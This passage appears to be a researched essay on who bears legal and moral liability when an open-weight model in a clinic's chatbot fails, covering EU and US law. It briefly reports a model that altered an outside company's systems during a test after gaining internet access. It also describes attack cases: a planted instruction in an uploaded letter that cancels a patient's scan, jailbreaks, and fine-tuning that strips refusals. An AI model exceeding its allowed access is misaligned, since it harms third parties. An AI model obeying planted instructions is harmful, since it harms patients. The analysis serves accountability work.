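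Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had four main duties. They must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses. This exemption removes one of the few legal duties that might have helped the clinic check Meta's training. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but it doesn't have to describe the attacks it trained the model against.

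PPC Land reports that the exemption requires a licence without commercial restrictions. Apache 2.0 meets this condition, but the Muse Model License probably doesn't, because large hosts need a separate agreement. A clinic that builds on Muse Spark Open may therefore be entitled to more information from Meta than one that builds on Glimmer, which has the more permissive licence.

The summary of training data is less useful to a deployer. *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, scores parts of Meta's summary for the original Muse Spark model. The part on the document itself scored 72% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. Even a perfect summary would describe only where the data came from, so a deployer could not use it to judge how well the model resists attack.

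The open-source exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so by the formula it would pass that threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

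The Act requires some developers to search for failures, but it doesn't require adversarial training. The search also concerns dangers to society at large. A developer could meet all these duties and still release a model that cancels appointments when it reads an instruction to do so in a letter.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The contractor changes Glimmer's weights, which may make the contractor or the clinic the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that this should happen only in exceptional circumstances.

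Modifiers often don't know how much computation the developer used. The law firm Freshfields explains that if they can't estimate it, they should use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

Suppose the contractor fine-tunes a model with 31 billion parameters, such as the largest Gemma 4, on 100 million tokens. That is about 300,000 letters of 250 words each. The computation is

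6 × (31 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations

The threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 is roughly 1,800 times higher. The contractor could go through the letters ten times and still reach only about 1/180 of it. Reaching it would take about 180 billion tokens, far more text than any clinic has.

If the contractor did cross the threshold, its duties would cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as work on the same model.

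The computation used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much ability the modifier may have added, but it poorly reflects how much safety may have been lost. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to make most attacks succeed. If each example had 500 tokens, training a 31-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 9 × 10^15 operations. The fallback threshold is about 3.6 million times higher. The contractor could therefore ruin Glimmer's refusals without anyone becoming the provider of a new model, though the clinic would still be responsible for the chatbot as a system.

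The one-third figure comes from guidelines, not the Act. The Commission can change it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. A business that plans unusually heavy training should check the current guidelines.

### What the AI Act requires of the clinic

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its rules. The dates below come mainly from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

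| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, and enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
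| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The transparency rules already apply to the clinic, and Glimmer's open licence doesn't exempt it. As the system's provider, the clinic must make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It must also ensure that the chatbot's text is marked in a way software can detect, with some exceptions. The clinic has to help its staff learn enough about AI to run the chatbot, although the 2026 amendments removed the requirement to ensure a particular level of knowledge.

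The chatbot's intended use determines whether the high-risk rules will apply. Booking appointments and repeating a leaflet probably don't make it a medical device, but recommending a dose for a particular patient could. Under EU rules, most software that informs treatment decisions needs an outside assessment, and that requirement would also make the chatbot high-risk under the AI Act. Explaining a specialist's letter is more likely to make it a medical device than quoting a leaflet, especially if the chatbot comments on what the patient should do next. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, so the clinic should be careful about letting the chatbot decide who needs an urgent appointment.

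If the chatbot were high-risk, the clinic as provider would have to manage its risks, document it and make it resistant to attacks, which under the Act include inputs designed to make a model fail. The clinic would therefore be responsible for making the chatbot withstand jailbreaks, whatever training Meta had given the model. As deployer, the clinic would also have to monitor the chatbot, assign competent staff to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

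The details of the rules are still incomplete. The amendments coincided with draft Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Parliament's researchers counted only one technical standard for high-risk AI published by October 2026, which covers quality management. Because the rules were postponed, no court can yet have enforced them against a clinic.

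Authorities can fine a business up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the transparency rules, but none of that money goes to injured patients. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

A patient who wants compensation in the EU can claim under national negligence law or the new Product Liability Directive. The Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause, even if they took reasonable care. EU countries must apply it to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

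The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The clinic's logs could then be important evidence for either side.

The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a business that develops a product for its own use or has another company make one. The clinic that commissioned the chatbot is therefore probably its manufacturer. A clinic that bought a finished chatbot would be in a different position. In 2011, the Court of Justice held that the previous directive did not govern the liability of a hospital in Besançon that had burned a patient with another company's defective heated mattress. National law could still make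 the hospital pay.

Meta may also be liable, because the Directive covers makers of defective components. But the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a commercial product, the business can be liable for the software's defects, while the software's author is not.

Whether Glimmer falls under this exclusion is uncertain. Meta doesn't charge for the weights, and the Directive's explanatory text treats software as commercial when people pay for it with money or with personal data used for purposes such as advertising. A patient's lawyer could reply that Meta is a business and gains commercially when other companies adopt its models. Meta's argument would be weaker for Muse Spark Open, since some hosts need a commercial agreement.

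Meta released Glimmer in August 2026, so lawyers may also dispute whether the old rules or the new ones cover a copy that the clinic downloads in January. No court has ruled on these questions under the new Directive, because it doesn't apply until 9 December.

Even if the exclusion doesn't protect it, Meta could argue that the clinic's design was at fault. A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the product it was built into. Glimmer could cancel the scan only because the clinic had connected it to the calendar without requiring confirmation.

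Liability is harder to determine for a wrong answer about a dose than for a wrong cancellation. The Directive covers software but not information as such. In 2021, the Court of Justice decided under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. The clinic could argue that its chatbot's answer is also information. The patient could argue that the software itself is defective because it produces dangerous answers. Her argument seems stronger if better design or testing would have prevented the answer, but the new Directive doesn't resolve the question.

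The Directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If the chatbot reveals a diagnosis without causing such harm, the patient would have to rely on data protection law. Neither Meta nor the clinic can exclude its liability to her under the Directive by contract, so neither the Apache licence's "as is" clause nor a disclaimer on the clinic's website is a defence against her claim. The "as is" clause might still limit what the clinic can later recover from Meta.

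### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the United States, compensation for injury depends mostly on state law. In a negligence case, the patient must show that the clinic owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and harmed her as a result. The clinic's duty to its own patients is easy to establish, so the argument would be about whether its precautions were reasonable.

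A well-known formula from a 1947 federal case compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose a confirmation button costs $2,000 a year, and without it there is a 1% yearly chance of an injury worth $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the clinic should have added the button. Courts don't usually ask juries to do this calculation, and nobody would know the probability so precisely, but it shows why an inexpensive safeguard is hard to justify leaving out when the developer has already recommended it.

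A negligence claim against Meta would be harder. Meta didn't know the patient, warned deployers that its tests could not cover everything, and had no control over the contractor's fine-tuning. The patient would have to show that Meta should have made the original model safer and that doing so would have prevented her injury. If the released model refused the request in tests but the fine-tuned version complied, that would favour Meta.

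Product liability may not require proof of carelessness, but states differ on whether software counts as a product. Many states also treat clinics and hospitals as providers of a service rather than sellers of the equipment they use. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app, and Google, after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, including against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial. The ruling may help patients who want to sue a model's developer, but the mother alleged that Google had been closely involved with the app, whereas Meta has no contact with a clinic that only downloads Glimmer.

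Deployers have had less success blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but under a California law in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

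Another California law applies to clinics directly. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, it must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. In a chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The rule doesn't cover messages about scheduling or messages that a licensed professional has reviewed. The clinic's chatbot handles both clinical questions and scheduling, so showing the notice all the time would be simplest. Texas also requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

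Federal privacy law applies to a clinic that bills insurers electronically, as most do. The clinic has to secure patients' messages even if it runs the model on its own server. If it rents a model instead, the host must sign a contract to protect the data.

### The federal review of new models

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models. Little is public about the program, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

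MacCarthy criticises the exclusion and gives Muse Spark as an example. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that the closed Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after a testing firm's error gave it internet access. Muse Spark Open is based on the next version.

Because of the exclusion, the clinic can't assume the US government examined an open model before release. The clinic would probably have learned little about its own chatbot from a review, since the program concerns the risks of highly capable models. The lack of a review also doesn't change the clinic's duties to patients.

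### Which law applies to which failure

The clinic's legal position depends on the kind of failure and the country. The table applies if the clinic commissioned the chatbot and put it into service after 9 December 2026.

| Failure | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Negligence under national law; product liability if the answer counts as a software defect | Negligence; perhaps product liability |
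| A planted instruction cancels a scan and the delay causes injury | Negligence; product liability, with a possible claim against Meta | Negligence; a claim against Meta is harder |
| The chatbot reveals another patient's letter | Data protection law, including compensation and fines | Federal and state privacy law |
| The chatbot doesn't disclose that it is an AI | A possible fine under the AI Act | Depends on the state |

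In a negligence case, Meta's safety training could help the clinic show that it chose the model carefully. A court would give this more weight if the clinic had also tested the fine-tuned version and followed Meta's advice on guardrails. If the clinic had relied on the model card alone, the patient's lawyer could quote Meta's statement that its testing "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios".

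## Who should answer for a failure

Courts in different countries could rule differently in the case of the patient who missed her scan. Lawmakers who want better rules and a clinic negotiating with its contractor have to consider who should answer for such a failure, regardless of current law. People who argue about this often mean different things by "responsibility".

### Causal, moral and forward-looking responsibility

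A person is causally responsible for a harm if it would not have happened without something that person did. Many people were causally responsible for the cancellation. An attacker planted the instruction, Meta trained the model that followed it, the contractor fine-tuned that model, and the clinic connected it to the calendar. The patient also helped cause it by uploading the letter, but nobody would blame her.

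Moral responsibility means deserving blame. A person usually deserves blame only if they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, about the danger. To deserve blame for a particular harm, they must also have been careless in a way that made a difference to whether it happened. For example, if Meta carelessly skipped a test of Spanish jailbreaks, that doesn't make Meta blameworthy when its model obeys an English instruction in a letter. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the legal version of this rule, which requires an injured person to show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury.

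Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to repair the damage or prevent the next failure, and it doesn't depend on blame. A receptionist who discovers that certain letters trigger cancellations did nothing wrong, but she should turn the tool off because she is able to.

Some legal scholars fear a "responsibility gap", in which an AI causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, so nobody can be blamed. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer who builds a high-risk system and fails to reduce the risk remains responsible for the resulting harm. The gap is narrow for the clinic's chatbot because, although nobody could have predicted this particular letter, Meta had published a test in which 28.4% of such attacks succeeded, and both Meta and the clinic could have acted on it.

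### The cheapest avoider

A different approach is to hold liable whoever could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, regardless of blame. Having to pay gives that party a reason to take the precaution. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommended this principle for AI in comments to the US standards agency NIST.

Suppose planted instructions cost each clinic an average of $5,000 a year. A confirmation button costs a clinic $2,000 a year and prevents 90% of the loss. Better training costs Meta $1 million a year and halves the loss that would otherwise remain at every clinic. The totals in the table are the cost of the precautions plus the losses they don't prevent.

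| Precautions | Yearly cost with 1,000 clinics | Yearly cost with 10,000 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $50 million |
| Better training only | $3.5 million | $26 million |
| Button only | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Both | $3.25 million | $23.5 million |

With 1,000 clinics, the button alone is cheapest. Above 4,000, both the button and the training are worth having, but a rule that puts the whole loss on the clinics gives Meta no reason to pay for the training. In theory the clinics could pay Meta to do it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between the original developer and a business that builds on its model can affect who bears the risk. But a clinic that downloads Glimmer under a standard licence doesn't negotiate the terms.

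In practice, nobody has the figures for this calculation. Meta doesn't know how many clinics run its model, and the clinics can't estimate what better training would cost. ICLE would let courts decide case by case and expect developers to take reasonable measures in proportion to their control over users.

### The case for the deployer

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to products built to meet particular customers' needs, not to the models underneath. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should bear no liability for misuse or modification of their models indefensible. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) take a milder position in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, proposing that liability for open models should fall first on the deployer who adapts the model to a purpose.

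One reason is that the clinic chose how to use the model, and *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) notes that much of the risk depends on the use. Meta released a general-purpose model so that people would find uses like this, but it never decided that Glimmer should explain specialists' letters. Ramakrishnan argues that the range of possible uses is too wide for a developer to foresee every way they could go wrong. This is a good defence for the developer when the mistake is peculiar to a clinic, such as a wrong dose, but a poor one when the failure comes from planted instructions, which threaten any product that reads documents from outside.

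The clinic also knows its users, including which languages they speak and that some of them are frightened or take warfarin. But Meta knows more about the model, and the clinic can't predict how the model will treat these patients just from knowing them. The clinic can learn some of this by testing, but a few hundred trials will miss rare failures, and a small clinic may not be able to afford more.

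The deployer's most important advantage is control over the system around the model. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), an essay by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that permissions, human approval and the ability to undo an action determine who can still prevent harm. Buytaert adds that the Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website merely because its owner used Drupal's code. This reasoning fits the case of the cancelled scan, where a confirmation button would probably have prevented the cancellation. It fits the sleeping tablets less well, because the patient reads the wrong dose without anyone approving it first. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that the business in contact with the user may lack the knowledge, technology or power to correct a fault in the model. Even if the clinic can't correct the chatbot's answers, it can withdraw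 the chatbot, so it still controls whether patients face the risk.

Finally, profit is a weak basis for choosing between the clinic and Meta. In an 1880 case about a traction engine, an English judge held that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and should stop if the profits can't cover it. The clinic profits because the chatbot saves staff time, but Meta may profit too, for example if free models increase demand for something else it sells. Ramakrishnan also objects that useful activities often benefit people who pay nothing for them, so making those who run an activity pay for all its harm can shut down something worth having. That objection would excuse the clinic as much as Meta, because patients get free information at night.

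### The case for the developer

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) rejects the assumption that giving a model away frees the developer from responsibility. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi compares donated code with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's charitable motive makes no difference to liability, though legislatures have since given donors limited protection. Choi also considers it impractical to leave all inspection of open-source code to the commercial users who rely on it. A model's weights are even harder to inspect, because nobody can tell from reading them how the model will respond to a particular letter.

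Only Meta knows in detail which attacks it trained Glimmer against. Kretschmer and colleagues would let developers escape liability only if they disclose enough about their inputs, including training data. But even complete knowledge of the training doesn't reveal every flaw, and a developer that expects to be liable for the flaws it knows about may prefer not to look for them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of liability, because society relies on developers to discover these risks. Developers would have less reason to avoid looking if they were also liable for flaws that reasonable testing would have found. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can solve the problem alone, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate.

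Meta can also correct a flaw once for everyone who later downloads the model, while each clinic can protect only itself. This advantage shrinks after release, because Meta can't install the correction on copies that clinics already have. Meta should therefore do most of this work before release. Afterwards it can still follow the example of Drupal's security team, which keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade.

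A company that offers a model to everyone can expect some deployers to have no security staff. Still, makers of ordinary products also know that some customers will be careless, and US courts don't require car dealers to check that buyers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, he would hold the university responsible but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to suspect carelessness.

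The developer in that example made an agreement with a known partner, whereas Meta doesn't choose who downloads Glimmer. That gives Meta a good reason to make the safest setup the easiest to install, for instance by packaging the model with its filters switched on, but it doesn't make Meta answerable for every careless clinic.

The developer also can't recall a release, even if people later discover new ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. Meta chose to give up control of its models, which weakens any argument that its responsibility ended when its control did. A developer that won't be able to correct a mistake after release has reason to check more carefully beforehand. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use them before publishing the weights. Petropoulos and colleagues say that developers currently decide by their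 own judgement, without shared standards. They give the example of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations.

MacCarthy disagrees with people who think it is pointless to require safeguards in open models because anyone can remove them. He argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. The clinic's situation supports his argument, because the clinic does not want to remove Glimmer's refusals and needs them to work.

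### Sharing responsibility by control and knowledge

Buytaert would make developers answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. However, controlling a setting isn't enough to make someone responsible for a risk they don't know about. The clinic controls the temperature setting but may not know that a higher temperature can help an attacker who repeats a prompt. Meta does know, so it should at least warn the clinic.

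Kretschmer and colleagues divide responsibility by the source of the problem and by whether the system keeps changing. In their example, a camera reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes the layout of its plates, the developer should supply an update, but if a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. For a continually updated chat system, they want the developer and the deployer to share responsibility for attacks.

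A copy of Glimmer on the clinic's server is more like the camera, so the clinic alone would answer for a planted letter. Oddly, Meta would share responsibility for attacks on a model it maintains, but could avoid that responsibility by publishing the model's weights and leaving deployers to manage it. The condition that developers disclose their inputs makes responsibility harder to avoid this way, but still possible.

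Hacker and Holweg treat every output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model, with the customiser's share growing as the changes become more extensive. They recommend keeping a copy of the original model. After a failure, investigators can give both versions the same input. If only the modified version fails, the fault probably lies with the modification or the way the deployer used the model. Because answers to the same input can vary, investigators would need to repeat the test many times. If the original gave a dangerous answer in 2 of 200 trials, 90 dangerous answers from the modified version in as many trials would be convincing evidence, but 5 would prove little.

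Responsibility is harder to divide when the model acts on its own. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls the output closely or the developer can foresee how people will use it. The clinic's chatbot may meet neither condition, since nobody at the clinic approves each step and Meta has never seen the calendar. A confirmation button would restore some control and make responsibility easier to assign.

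Sharing responsibility can leave an injured patient with several parties who each blame the others. One solution is to let her recover the full amount from any responsible party, who can then claim a share back from the rest. She would probably choose the richest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a product by the startup Monica AI that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it caused harm, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Courts could reduce this unfairness by first requiring evidence that the developer was careless.

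### Whether liability would end open releases

Mark Zuckerberg argues in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) that broad access to AI keeps power in balance, that limiting what individuals can use leads to centralisation, and that restricting open-source AI would be a mistake. He also announced that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. That gives someone other than Zuckerberg responsibility for release decisions, but he doesn't discuss who should compensate a person injured by an open model.

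Developers who give away their models' weights have a particular reason to fear liability, because they can't cover claims by charging more. Suppose a model has 10 million deployments, and one in 100,000 leads to a $500,000 claim. The claims total $50 million, or $5 per deployment. A company that sells access can add that $5 to its price. If a developer of open models had to pay every claim, it might stop releasing weights, and deployers would then depend on a few closed services.

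ICLE likewise warns that heavy burdens on open development could concentrate power in a few large companies. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, several US states have sought to codify or expand frontier developers' liability when others misuse or modify their models. Many of these rules exempt cheaper models, so open models face a sudden increase in legal risk as they approach the frontier. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that new technologies, such as Covid vaccines and SpaceX's rockets, have often had limited exposure to lawsuits.

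Limiting a developer's liability leaves the patient to bear the cost of an injury unless somebody else pays. The argument about concentration is strong against making developers pay for every injury, but weaker against making them pay for carelessness. Ramakrishnan explains the difference with questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would train its model to refuse far too often. If it had to pay only for unjustified answers, it could still let the model help the woman with the sleeping tablets.

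Holding deployers responsible for every failure could also concentrate power. A small clinic that had to answer for every flaw in Glimmer might switch to a large closed service that promised to cover the clinic's losses.

### Four cases

Suppose the clinic runs Meta's model unchanged, and a user draws out dangerous advice with a jailbreak that researchers published a year before the release. If a reasonable developer would have tested for this attack, Meta should bear most of the responsibility, because it could have tested once on behalf of everyone. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer who carelessly built an easily exploited tool may share liability with the attacker.

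Ramakrishnan cites a US ruling under which a court may conclude that carelessness caused an accident if it made that kind of accident more likely. This would make it harder for Meta to argue that nobody can prove a test would have prevented the harm. That seems fair, because Meta has the best evidence of what it would have done with a bad test result.

The clinic bears more of the responsibility if Meta had disclosed the weakness. A clinic that has read the 28.4% figure for planted instructions and still lets its chatbot cancel scans without confirmation has chosen to take that risk. If the attack became known only after the release, Meta could not have trained the model against it, and its main duty would be to warn deployers.

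In another case, fine-tuning on the contractor's harmless letters removes the model's refusals. Ramakrishnan's university example and Hacker and Holweg's comparison both suggest that the contractor, who could easily have tested the result, should answer for the failure. The comparison shows at which stage the refusals disappeared, but not whether Meta could have made them harder to remove. Meta publishes weights for people to fine-tune, and researchers have known since 2023 that harmless data can remove refusals. Hacker and Holweg make an exception to their general rule when a developer fails to warn about a known limitation, so Meta should answer for part of the harm if it gave no clear warning. A warning would matter less to a professional contractor, who should know the research, than to a clinic employee who follows a tutorial. The clinic shares the blame if it put the new version online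 without testing it.

A deployer is most clearly responsible when it skips filters that the developer recommended, because it knew of the precaution and could have taken it. The fact that other deployers skip filters too would not excuse it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, and the same standard makes moral sense.

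But skipping the filter matters only if it would have stopped the failure. A content filter such as Llama Guard might have caught advice on how to overdose, but probably not an instruction to cancel an appointment, which fits none of its categories. The developer's advice also has to be specific enough to follow. If a sentence such as "add appropriate guardrails" were enough to transfer all responsibility, every developer would include it. Kretschmer and colleagues want to stop developers from using contracts to pass the duty to correct a continuously updated system to deployers, and developers shouldn't be able to pass on that duty through vague advice either.

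Suppose a developer's model card describes a model as highly resistant to jailbreaks, although the developer's own tests found that one attack usually worked. The developer should bear most of the responsibility, because it alone knew the result and the clinic relied on its description. A developer that made the same claim without running the test would be careless, though not dishonest. A phrase like Google's "minimal policy violations" is harder to judge, because it could be true and still lead a hopeful reader to expect too much. The clinic would share the blame, however, if the same attack had worked in its own tests and it launched the chatbot anyway.

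Punishing only false claims would encourage developers to publish less about their models, since they can't be punished for claims they don't make. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every developer to report a minimum set of test results, including failed tests. They could then hold developers who omit required results responsible for failures that those results would have helped deployers avoid.
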